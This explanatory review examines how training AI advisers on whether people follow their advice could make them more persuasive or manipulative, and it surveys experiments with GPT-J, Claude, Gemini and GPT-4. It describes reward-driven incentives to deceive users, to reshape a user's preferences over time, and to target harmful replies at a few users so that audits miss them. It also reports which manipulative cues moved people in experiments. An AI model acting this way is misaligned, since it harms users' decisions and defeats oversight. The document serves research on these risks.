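# Training AI advice on people's responses: how repeated feedback could make it more persuasive, and the risk of manipulation

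## What it means to train advice on people's responses

An AI adviser is a computer system that writes recommendations for people making decisions. Today it is usually a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting the next word. Developers can keep training such a system after release by recording whether people follow each piece of advice and adjusting the system to write more of what people follow. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) proposed this kind of training in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, after a die-rolling experiment on honesty. An algorithm would write advice over multiple rounds and receive feedback after every text. Human advisers would receive the same feedback to keep the comparison fair.

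For example, a gym might sell monthly and annual memberships and use a system on its website to write each visitor a short text recommending the annual plan. Software scores the text 1 if the visitor takes the annual plan and 0 otherwise. After several hundred visitors, the developers update the system to make texts like those that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely. The next visitors read texts from the updated system, and the process repeats.

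The system is the adviser, and the visitor is the target, which papers also call the advisee, persuadee or receiver. A round consists of one message, the visitor's response to it and the resulting feedback. Feedback is any information the adviser receives about the response, and the reward is the score that training tries to raise. The policy is the rule the adviser uses to pick its next message, based on the information it has received so far. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes behaviour more likely when it has earned a higher reward.

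Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers tune chatbots, illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat. It begins by switching the heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature, and after many trials learns to heat the room when it is cold. A language model, by contrast, already writes fluently when this training begins, and it has picked up persuasive and manipulative habits from text on the internet, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A trained adviser could therefore already influence people in some of the same ways before this training began.

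Developers decide what counts as feedback. The gym scores a choice, while other developers score a change of opinion or a rating such as a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes such ratings as attractive to companies because they cost nothing to collect and fit the companies' commercial interest in satisfied users. The decision matters because the same text can score well on one measure and badly on another. A visitor may enjoy a text and ignore its advice, or follow advice that he comes to resent a month later.

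Real responses are also slow to gather, so developers often train a second system, a reward model, to predict how people will respond, and then train the adviser on those predictions. Lambert calls this signal a proxy at best: with enough training, the adviser may find texts that the reward model scores highly but that people do not care for. Another substitute is a simulated target, a language model or statistical model that plays the visitor. "Persuasive AI" can therefore mean a model not trained on responses at all, one trained on the responses of simulated people, or one trained on the responses of real people. A finding about any of these does not carry over to the others without further evidence.

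The last term is the horizon, the number of rounds, including the present one, that count toward a text's score. The gym's horizon is a single round, since only today's choice counts. Chatbots are usually trained this way too. As Lambert describes it, the model receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets one score, and the reply doesn't affect the next prompt. If the gym scored each text by the fees the visitor paid over the following two years, a text that lost a sale today could still earn a high reward.

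### Three kinds of repetition

An AI adviser can adapt within one conversation. If a visitor objects that the annual plan is expensive, for example, the adviser can answer with a price per visit. Its policy has not changed. The objection is now part of its input, so a language model can adapt this way without any training on people's responses. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts this real-time adjustment among the reasons generative AI brings a new profile of risk. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot that fails to convince someone can try another approach while the person is still there, and aim it at whatever weakness their last answer revealed.

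Training can improve this skill, but if the score arrives only at the end, a conversation of ten messages earns just one number. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* that this number doesn't show which moves drove the success. They instead read the internal state of a simulated persuadee at every turn. Nobody can read a real person's internal state this way, although a developer could interrupt the conversation and ask.

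When an assistant learns about one person over many rounds, the person may change along the way. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user called Alice who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by repeating her own advice to her. Alice could then end up truly content with a diet that she once asked it to prevent. We can't tell from her final satisfaction whether the assistant served her well, because the assistant helped to produce that satisfaction. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that prolonged contact also lets an assistant influence a person in steps too small for the person to notice.

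The most important factor here is the horizon, meaning how many future rounds count toward the adviser's reward. An adviser rewarded only for the current round gains nothing by making the user easier to influence later. With a longer horizon, doing so can increase its reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues observe that a recommender system cannot addict a user in a single step but could do so over many. A short horizon does not fully remove the risk. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that it can create other incentives to influence people, and a company that keeps retraining and retuning a short-horizon system may unintentionally select for whatever raises long-run profits.

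In the gym's original loop, the policy learns from many people and then advises new ones. Each visitor may read one text and never return, while the policy changes between visitors. Someone who arrives after ten thousand others therefore reads advice shaped by all their choices, but has no comparable experience of the adviser. The proposal by Leib and colleagues fits this pattern most naturally, since each participant in their experiment read a single text, though they do not specify whether later rounds would involve the same readers.

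Besides the obvious risk of scale, such pooled learning carries a risk of selectivity. If a few people reward a harmful kind of reply and can be recognized by how they write, a model can learn to give that reply only to them. Williams and colleagues are concerned about this case because someone checking a sample of ordinary conversations would find little wrong.

A commercial chatbot can use several kinds of feedback at the same time. It adapts to a user's last message, it may store notes on that user for months, and its developer may retrain it on all users' reactions. Any study of repeated feedback therefore needs to specify whether the next round involves the same person or a new one.

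### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Researchers do not fully agree on these words. El-Sayed and colleagues treat persuasion as the umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Part of it is rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is also part of it. Their definition of a manipulative output has three conditions:

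1. it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences;
2. it does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information;
3. it is likely, in doing so, to undermine the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making.

On this account, deception is the kind of manipulation that creates a false belief. Playing on someone's emotions can be manipulative without creating one.

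Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. He does not count manipulation as persuasion. The disagreement is about the meaning of a word, but it affects how one reads a headline about persuasive machines, because persuasion in the broader sense may include trickery.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues set out four properties that definitions of manipulation draw on, without settling on one definition: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. By intent they mean only that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which avoids any claim about a machine's inner life. Each property raises problems. A test of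 covertness fits poorly with the guilt trip, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cites as a form of emotional manipulation, even though covertness seems central to the concept. A test of harm requires judging which changes in a person are bad, and that judgment is politically contested on all but minor subjects.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulation as covert optimisation for an objective that the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect. An AI adviser comes close to meeting this definition if it is scored on whether users follow its advice and they don't know this, even if every sentence it writes is true.

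*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a test for deception that needs no access to mental states. A system counts as believing a claim if it acts differently when the claim is true and when it is false. When it promotes a claim, it is persuading if it acts as though the claim were true and deceiving if it does not. Researchers can check how it acts by changing the inputs and watching the output. Deception does not require lying, because true statements can also mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells him about real, recent crashes.

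Suppose the gym's adviser has three texts. The first uses rational persuasion, showing with arithmetic that the annual plan is cheaper for anyone who trains more than twice a week. The second plays on the visitor's shame about his body, which is manipulation without a false belief. The third uses deception, falsely claiming that the offer ends tonight. A visitor who signs up after reading any of them produces the same score of 1.

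In an invented example, 100 visitors read each text, and 20 sign up after the arithmetic, 25 after the shaming and 30 after the false deadline. The average rewards are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, so training moves the adviser towards the false deadline. If the figures were reversed, training would move it towards the arithmetic. The reward depends on whether people sign up, regardless of whether the text is honest, so the outcome of training depends on what people respond to and which texts the adviser tries. In this sense, Williams and colleagues hold that systems trained to maximise a reward have an incentive to influence its source by any means possible. Carroll, Chan and colleagues caution that limited data or insufficient training may keep a system from ever acting on that incentive.

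The score also doesn't show whether the advice was good for the person. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an adult who is persuaded, with sound reasons, to give a child a nutritious meal that contains an ingredient the child is allergic to. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) therefore separate process harm, the attempt to bypass a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, a change in belief or behaviour that works against the person's interests. They measure process harm by counting manipulative cues in what the model writes. As a proxy for outcome harm, they measure how far people's beliefs and behaviour shift. They call this "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because both honest and manipulative cues may cause a shift.

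Labelling the texts before training would help only partly, because real messages mix legitimate and manipulative methods. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits while also shaming the client's body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

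### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical work starts with a reward and a description of how people respond, and derives which behaviour would earn the most reward. This can expose an incentive before anyone builds the system, but it cannot establish that training would produce the behaviour or that people respond as assumed. The conclusions can also depend heavily on the assumptions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that the conclusion of one of their toy examples depends on the numbers they chose for the person's preferences.

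In a simulation, researchers can carry out thousands of rounds of training and observe the results, including in conversations about drug use or violence that nobody could responsibly stage with vulnerable people. The weak point is that the users are simulated. Akbulut and colleagues argue that an attempt at manipulation succeeds only if a human being changes his or her mind, and that tests with simulated users are limited by how realistic those users are. Williams and colleagues defend their simulated users by claiming only that the feedback is plausible for certain minorities of users, not that it represents users in general. Such a simulation is enough to show that a training method can produce a behaviour, but not how common the behaviour would be among real users.

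Experiments on people provide real responses. Researchers randomly assign participants to receive advice or not, and measure the effect of the advice as the difference between the groups, usually in percentage points (pp) on a scale from 0 to 100. With an ordinary model, the experiment measures how persuasive that model already is. To find out what training on responses adds, researchers need to compare the model before and after such training, preferably on people whose responses were not used in it. Experimenters may not cause real harm, so Akbulut and colleagues use low stakes as an indicator of larger ones. Participants are also paid to read the advice, whereas Simon argues that getting people's attention is the difficult part of persuasion outside the laboratory.

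People use deployed systems for long periods and with real stakes, but outsiders rarely have access to these systems. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that researchers need a company's permission to study its recommender system, and the company has little reason to grant it when the findings might damage its reputation. People's views and habits also change without any adviser, so a record of users changing does not prove that the system changed them. A company could test this by keeping some users on an older version for comparison, but an outside researcher who has only the conversations cannot run that test.

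## The die-rolling experiment that posed the question

The idea of training an adviser on people's choices came from an experiment that didn't include such training. In an article for the *Economic Journal*, Leib and colleagues asked whether advice from an AI can lead people to break an ethical rule for money, and how it compares with advice from a person. They used a standard task from behavioural economics, in which a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. Researchers can't tell whether any one participant lied, but they can detect lying across a group, because honest reports would average 3.5 and about one in six would be a six.

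### Writing the advice

The researchers first recruited 367 people online as advisers and asked each to write advice to a stranger who was about to roll a die. They randomly assigned the advisers to promote either honesty or dishonesty. Advisers promoting honesty could earn £3 if a reader reported the true roll, and those promoting dishonesty could earn £3 if a reader reported a six. The texts had to be at least 50 words long and could not mention the adviser's bonus. They also could not contain numbers, because a language model trained on them might have inserted numbers at random.

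The AI adviser was GPT-J, an open-source language model with six billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). Leib and colleagues fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a small set of examples, once with the honesty-promoting texts and once with the dishonesty-promoting ones. They write in their appendix that they looked for a middle point, because too much fine-tuning would have made GPT-J repeat its examples almost word for word and too little would have left it writing gibberish. They then gave it a one-line instruction to write advice for the game and collected 302 texts.

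The researchers dropped texts of more than 100 words from both sets. Two coders who knew nothing of the experiment's design then checked whether samples were coherent, gave clear advice in the intended direction and followed the writing rules. Of the AI texts, 79% passed, against 57% of the human honesty-promoting texts and 65% of the human dishonesty-promoting ones. From the passing texts with an adequate grammar score, the researchers drew 20 of each kind at random, 80 in all.

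The "honesty-promoting" texts are named for what they recommend, and some of them are untruthful. One text by GPT-J includes the warning that "the computer can see everything", and a human adviser also claimed that the computer knew the roll. Both claims were false because the roll was private. Several dishonesty-promoting texts, however, rely on the accurate point that nobody would find out.

### What readers reported

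A new group of 1,817 people then did the task. Each received £1.20 for taking part, and one in ten was also paid £0.50 for each point of the die roll they reported. The researchers divided them into nine groups of about 200. One group read no advice. Each person in the other eight groups read one text, written by either a person or GPT-J, that promoted either honesty or dishonesty. Four of these groups were told whether a person or GPT-J had written the text, and the other four were told only that the two were equally likely. The table gives the results for readers who did not know the source.

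| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.66% |
| AI, promoting dishonesty | 4.60 | 32.44% |
| Human, promoting dishonesty | 4.59 | 38.92% |
| AI, promoting honesty | 4.01 | 21.94% |
| Human, promoting honesty | 3.93 | 19.29% |
| Expected if everyone were honest | 3.50 | 16.67% |

Advice promoting dishonesty raised the average reported roll by about 15% when it came from the AI, and human advice of the same kind had practically the same effect. Advice promoting honesty made no detectable difference, whichever source it came from. Reports could have fallen, since people who read no advice reported an average of half a point more than honest rolls would give. People who read the human advice promoting dishonesty reported more sixes than those who read the AI version, but with about 200 readers in each group, a gap of that size could easily arise by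 chance (p = 0.17).

Readers could not tell AI texts from human ones. When asked to guess the source, 401 of 803 were right, almost exactly half. The breakdown in the appendix shows that people guessed "AI" about 57% of the time whichever kind of text they had read, so readers of AI texts were right 57% of the time and readers of human texts 43%.

Telling readers the source of the advice made no difference to their behaviour either. Those who knew that an AI had written their dishonesty-promoting text reported 4.62 on average, against 4.60 for those who did not know. A study can miss a difference because it is too small, so the researchers also compared two statistical models of the reports. The data were over two million times more likely under a model that used only the type of advice than under one that added the source, its disclosure and all their interactions. This is good evidence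 that disclosure did little in this task, where the text was short and following it paid.

The researchers suspected that dishonesty-promoting advice gives people an excuse. After the task, participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how appropriate, common and justifiable it was to report more than one had rolled. Among those who knew the source, readers of dishonesty-promoting advice gave higher ratings than readers of honesty-promoting advice on all three questions:

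- 34 against 26 for how appropriate it was
- 76 against 67 for how common it was
- 41 against 28 for how justifiable it was

This pattern held whether the adviser was a person or an AI. Readers also assigned human and AI advisers a similar, fairly small share of the responsibility for their own reports.

Leib and colleagues note that the advice may have changed people's view of lying and so their behaviour, or people may have lied first and adjusted their stated views afterwards. The guilt ratings also fit only loosely with the idea that the advice gave people an excuse. People who read dishonesty-promoting advice reported slightly more guilt than people who read no advice, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They had also lied more, so the advice might still have reduced the guilt they would otherwise have felt.

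Self-interest is a simpler explanation for why only one kind of advice worked. Readers earned more by reporting a higher number, so honesty cost them money. The researchers conclude that people willingly take an AI's advice when it agrees with what they already prefer. The experiment therefore shows that a short text can lead people to do something they were already tempted to do, but it gives no evidence that such a text can persuade them to act against their own interest.

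A bonus paid only for sixes might have produced unusually extreme advice, so the researchers added a version with aligned incentives. In this version, 207 new advisers earned the same as their reader, £0.50 for each point reported, and could recommend either honesty or lying. After screening, 16 of the 20 human texts recommended lying, as did 11 of the 20 texts from a GPT-J model fine-tuned on this advice. Another 793 people read these texts. When they weren't told the source, they reported an average of 4.57 after human advice and 4.26 after AI advice. When they were told, the averages were 4.47 and 4.56. All of these averages except 4.26 were clearly above the 3.99 reported by people who received no advice.

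These added groups provide evidence about incentives as well as robustness. A financial stake in the reader's report was enough to lead most advisers in the final sample to recommend lying without being told to. GPT-J had no stake, but it also recommended lying because that advice was common in the examples.

### Why this is a baseline

GPT-J's training rewarded it for predicting the next word of human advice, and gave convincing and unconvincing texts equal weight. The researchers tested four of about 400 human texts on readers, but only to pay the advisers who had written them. The human advisers had a reason to be convincing, but none wrote a second text after learning how the first had done.

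The researchers chose this set-up to imitate the many assistants that simply produce relevant text and that nobody has optimised to be as convincing as possible. The data fit at least two explanations for the equal performance of human and machine. A short text may be unable to do more on such a task, because some people will not lie whatever they read. It may also be that neither adviser had practised, and that either could have done considerably better.

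Leib and colleagues suggest two extensions. To find the lower limit of the effect, researchers could drop the screening and let readers see whatever the model writes. To find the upper limit, they could train the algorithm on feedback and let human advisers learn from feedback too.

### The study behind the proposal

As a precedent for this second extension, they cite *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, trained a system to divide money among people and scored it by those people's votes. In each round of their game, one of four players gets ten coins, and the other three get equal amounts of ten or fewer. Each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which then grows by 60%. A referee divides the fund among the players. After ten rounds under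 one referee and ten under another, the players vote on which referee they would like to play under again.

The system learned to referee in four steps:

1. The researchers collected records of people playing the game, about 4,000 datasets in all.
2. They trained neural networks on these records to imitate how people play. These virtual players voted by a formula based on how much each of them had received relative to the coins it started with.
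3. They used reinforcement learning to adjust the referee so that it won more votes from the virtual players.
4. They tested the result on new people and used the new records to improve the virtual players, after which the cycle could begin again.

The researchers used virtual players because training on live ones would have cost too much and taken too long. According to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, the referee went through 10,000 updates, each based on 2,048 simulated votes, for a total of about 20 million.

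Real people nevertheless preferred the trained referee, which won 66.2% of votes against an equal split of the fund and 60.8% against a rule that gave players back their own contributions with the growth added. Its narrowest win, at 54.5%, was against a rule that paid players according to the share of their coins they had contributed. The trained referee's policy was close to this rule, except that the referee returned almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins.

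Koster and colleagues also compared the system with human referees. They recruited 61 former players, gave them about an hour's practice at dividing funds among virtual players, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. A new group of 244 people then played under both a human referee and the system, and 62.4% preferred the system. The human referees responded less than the system did to what players had contributed, and they gave too little to poorer players who had been generous.

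The human referees had an hour of practice, while the system learned from millions of simulated votes, an imbalance the researchers acknowledge. They add that people bring a lifetime's experience of fairness to the task. The human referees could also take a player's earlier rounds into account, which the system could not. The result shows that a heavily trained system can beat briefly trained people, but it doesn't show which of them learns more from the same amount of feedback.

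The referee is also only loosely comparable to an adviser. A referee changes how much money people receive, so players may vote for it simply because they did well under it. An adviser can only use words and doesn't change the payments. Later work has continued to study rules that affect payments. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), by several members of the team, reviews systems that learn to design auctions and tax policies. The referee study is therefore a model for the training procedure and the human comparison, but it provides no evidence about persuasion.

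### What the proposed test would need

For dishonesty-promoting advice, software can compute the reward from the report alone, giving 1 for a six and 0 for anything else, without knowing whether the reader lied. Honest readers will still report a six one time in six, by luck. This doesn't favour any text over another, but it makes real differences harder to see. If one text led 32% of readers to report a six and another led 39%, roughly the gap between the AI and human texts, researchers would need about 850 readers of each text to tell the two apart reliably, by the usual standards for planning an experiment. Reinforcement learning can pool what it learns from similar texts, so it need not test every pair this way, but a single reported six is very weak evidence that a text worked.

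The score used in training might also affect how an adviser learns to write. In the original experiment, the human and AI advisers tied on the average report, while the humans led on the share of sixes by a margin that chance could explain.

For honesty-promoting advice, the reward should be 1 when the report matches the roll, but only the reader knows the roll. Leib and colleagues ran into this problem when they had to pay their advisers. They used a separate version of the task in which the die appeared on a computer screen, so they could check the report against it. They needed this for only four readers. A trainer could use the same version for thousands of rounds, but readers could then be caught lying, and the adviser would learn what works on people whose rolls can be checked. It might learn to warn readers that someone can see their roll. That warning would be true during training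 but false in the private task, much like the false warnings already among the 80 texts. Secretly recording supposedly private rolls would avoid this, but it would deceive the participants, which the researchers took care not to do in the original experiment.

The trainer could also have 200 people read the same text, then score it by comparing their reports with what a fair die would produce. But the average of 200 reports is uncertain by about 0.2 points in either direction, and the average for people without advice is only 0.5 points away from what perfect honesty would produce. The effect of a text that halved the amount of lying would be barely detectable, and the adviser would get only one score for every 200 readers.

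The adviser could also earn a high group score without making anyone honest. If a text persuaded everyone to ignore the die and name a number at random, their reports would look like honest people's reports. If the trainer instead rewarded low averages, a text that persuaded people to report rolling a one would score higher than a text that persuaded them to tell the truth.

This is awkward because promoting honesty would be the harder test of persuasion. A trained adviser that made people more honest would have persuaded them to give up money, while one that raised the number of sixes might only have found better excuses for something readers already wanted to do. One workaround would be to reward an adviser whenever a reader reports a one. Anyone could compute that reward, and nearly every reader who complied would lose money. But the experiment would then measure compliance rather than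 honesty.

Other parts of the original design would also have to change. The researchers would need new readers for each round, because people who had already read several texts and rolled several times would no longer be comparable with those in the first experiment. For the final comparison, they would need an untrained copy of the model and another group of new readers. The coders could no longer remove texts before readers saw them, because the adviser would then learn only from the texts the coders had kept. They could still count the false claims in the texts afterwards, which would show whether any gain came from better reasons or from deception.

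Treating the human advisers and the language model equally could mean giving them the same number of rounds or the same number of hours. Equal rounds would show which learns more from the same amount of feedback. Equal hours would be closer to how companies would use them, but the model would then receive far more feedback. The original writing task took ten to fifteen minutes, so one person would need about 20 hours to write 100 texts, and a language model could write thousands in that time.

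Finally, the researchers would have to decide whether to train on real readers at all. At £1.20 each, 850 readers cost about £1,000 before bonuses, and training would involve many such groups. The researchers could save money by building virtual readers, as Koster and colleagues built virtual players, but the results would depend on how well the virtual readers imitated real people. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second referee on idealised players who cared only about maximising their own return. When 736 real people tried both referees, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations of human play. A virtual reader for the die task would have to predict which words lead a person to lie. The main experiment provides little data for building one, because its 1,604 readers produced only about 20 reports for each of the 80 texts.

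## What AI advice does to choices without such training

GPT-J, the AI adviser in the die-rolling experiment, was a small model trained on ordinary people's advice. Later experiments mostly used larger general-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini. The researchers only told the model which answer, product or cause to promote and let it talk to people. They did not reward it when someone followed its advice.

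The size of an effect depends on the comparison group. In some experiments this group had no adviser. In others it talked to a person, read information cards or chatted with an AI about something unrelated. A model may do much better than no adviser but hardly better than a page of arguments.

### Quiz answers with money at stake

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested advice in a quiz with cash prizes, where wrong advice could lose people money. They recruited 1,242 people online, 354 as persuaders and 888 as quiz takers. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions, including trivia and forecasts of real events. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue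 for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI, and that its input might not help.

The 50 most accurate quiz takers with a partner won £10 each, as did the 25 most accurate who worked alone. The researchers also offered the human persuaders money for quiz answers that matched the side they argued for. The table shows the share of correct answers.

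| Partner | When arguing for the right answer | When arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered accuracy by about 15 when it argued against the truth. The human persuaders moved accuracy by about 8 points in either direction. Since accuracy decided who won the £10 bonuses, people whom Claude misled were less likely to win one.

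The researchers also report compliance, the share of answers that matched the persuader's side. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, compliance was 46% with Claude and 35% with a human. These figures exaggerate the persuaders' success, because people who worked alone got about 30% of the answers wrong anyway. Claude therefore added roughly 15 percentage points.

About 91% of quiz takers paired with Claude recognised it as an AI, whereas readers in the die-rolling experiment did no better than chance at guessing whether their advice came from an AI. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. A statistical analysis linked part of Claude's lead over the human persuaders to words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely".

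A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, makes that explanation look weaker. DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. It raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for a falsehood. It did better than the human persuaders only at misleading people, and even that comparison is imprecise because the human persuaders had taken part in the earlier study, with different quiz takers.

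People who get 70% of questions right alone can gain at most 30 percentage points from good advice but can lose 70 from bad advice. Liu, Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of why bad advice had the larger effect. Questions that half the quiz takers could answer alone would be a fairer test of whether AI is better at deceiving people than at informing them.

Each persuader also faced the same target on all ten questions. Claude's lead over the human persuaders in compliance was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each further question, while the humans stayed about as effective as at the start. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for a wrong answer. Quiz takers who had once resisted a false argument from Claude became much less likely to follow its later ones, but they continued to follow its truthful arguments.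 Claude did not learn between questions, so the change was in the quiz takers. This loss of trust would not show up in training where each target reads only one message.

### Investments, donations and purchases

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered one of three kinds of decision:

- how to divide an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one
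- whether to support a public policy, such as police use of live facial recognition
- which of two food supplements to prefer

The researchers secretly told Gemini which side to promote. One version was also told to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive anyone. The comparison group turned over information cards instead of talking to Gemini. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiment measures what Gemini adds to one-sided information.

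Participants then had what they believed was a chance to spend a real bonus. They could invest it, donate it to a campaign group or exchange it for a trial supply of the supplement. The funds, groups and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. The last three rows include only people who began on the side that the AI or the cards opposed.

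| Outcome | Cards | Gemini, told not to deceive | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested some of the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Donated some of the bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Asked to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
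| Switched sides on the policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Among the choices that cost money, only investing shows a difference too large to attribute to chance. Even that result doesn't clearly show that participants followed Gemini's advice, because the bonus went into whatever mix of funds they chose. Someone who rejected Gemini's favoured fund and invested anyway counts the same as someone who adopted it. The conversation may instead have made people more confident about investing. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to Gemini let participants engage with the technical details more deeply than the cards did.

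Gemini had much larger effects on opinions about funds and policies. It did worse on supplements, perhaps because its safety rules made it stick closely to the information it had. Participants in the health task found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive than participants in the other tasks did. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. They were written as reviews by other users, while the finance cards summarised analysts' views.

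In the policy conversations, Gemini had nearly the same effect on opinions, petitions and donations whether or not it was instructed to manipulate people, even though 30.3% of its messages contained at least one manipulative cue with those instructions and 8.8% did without them. The two versions differed more elsewhere. On supplements, for example, only the version with manipulative instructions persuaded more people to switch than the cards did.

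Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end in agreement, while those that blamed another group or cast doubt on outside sources were more likely to. If these cues caused the outcomes, training on people's responses would favour blame and doubt over fear and guilt. But a model may also appeal to fear because someone is already resisting.

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), participants chose between two products after talking to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. The assistant asked about their preferences, then followed hidden instructions to steer them towards one of the products. This significantly influenced their choices. The researchers call their experiment simple and expect companies with extensive customer data to steer choices more effectively.

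*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a larger experiment in a realistic online shop, where some products had a "Sponsored" label. The chatbot strongly influenced choices, yet only 22.3% of the people it tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias. The researchers suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. In the die-rolling experiment, telling readers whether a person or an AI had written their text made no difference either. Neither kind of notice includes the adviser's instructions. Participants in the shopping experiment received a full explanation only afterwards, and they found it more informative than the labels.

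Retailers already record purchases, so they could use them as feedback to train such an assistant, as the gym does with its sign-ups.

### Preferences, intentions and opinions

Many experiments stop before the person being influenced has to act. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed a financial or an emotional decision with an AI. One version of the AI was neutral, and two had hidden instructions to influence the decision. People who talked to either manipulative version were significantly more likely to shift their preferences towards harmful options and away from the best one.

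The trial is small for a comparison of three versions, so it gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. Its comparison group also differs from the one in the Gemini study. The researchers expected the neutral AI to help people recognise the better option, so the difference between the groups may combine harm from one AI with help from the neutral one. With a group that decided without AI, researchers could measure the harm and the help separately.

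Intentions changed little in the Gemini study. Conversation raised the share of people who agreed to sign a petition by five or six percentage points compared with the cards. Requests for a financial or health adviser rose by at most three points, which could be due to chance. An intention to see an adviser is also an odd measure of manipulation, since a professional might correct bad advice from an AI.

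Most of the evidence concerns opinions, which are easier to measure than choices. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models talk to voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the models persuaded voters effectively by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with human persuaders in conversations on political topics. In one version, with 300 participants, the model could tailor its arguments to personal data about the target. According to Liu, Salvi and colleagues, the AI was more likely to increase agreement. Other evidence on tailoring is mixed. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile worked significantly better than general ones,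 while large experiments by Hackenburg's group (2025) found only small gains from personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to differences in how studies define and carry out tailoring.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants to find out whether AI is generally more persuasive than people. They expressed each difference in standard deviations so that results from different scales could be compared. On average, the AI did better by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, and the data are consistent with any average difference from 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of the AI. AI and human persuaders therefore did about equally well on average, which doesn't mean that the AI failed to persuade anyone.

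The results behind this average vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments, and the rest is chance. They tested whether the AI model, the subject, or the use of a conversation instead of a single message explained the variation, but none did on its own. A statistical model that combined all three accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In that model, conversations favoured the AI by about half a standard deviation compared with single messages.

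That estimate deserves little weight. The statistical model fits five differences to only 12 results, so an apparent pattern could easily be due to chance, as the researchers warn. It also ranks the old GPT-3 models as more persuasive than GPT-4 after adjusting for the other factors, which would be surprising if true. Conversation could plausibly help, since an AI can answer objections, but the best test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to a message or a conversation.

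The outcomes measured also limit the analysis. Ten of the 12 comparisons measured attitudes, two of those only through ratings of how effective a message seemed. One comparison measured intentions, among 386 people who read a health message written by GPT-4 or a person. Only the quiz with Claude measured a choice. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model in the analysis is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average is weak evidence about current models.

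### When opinions and actions come apart

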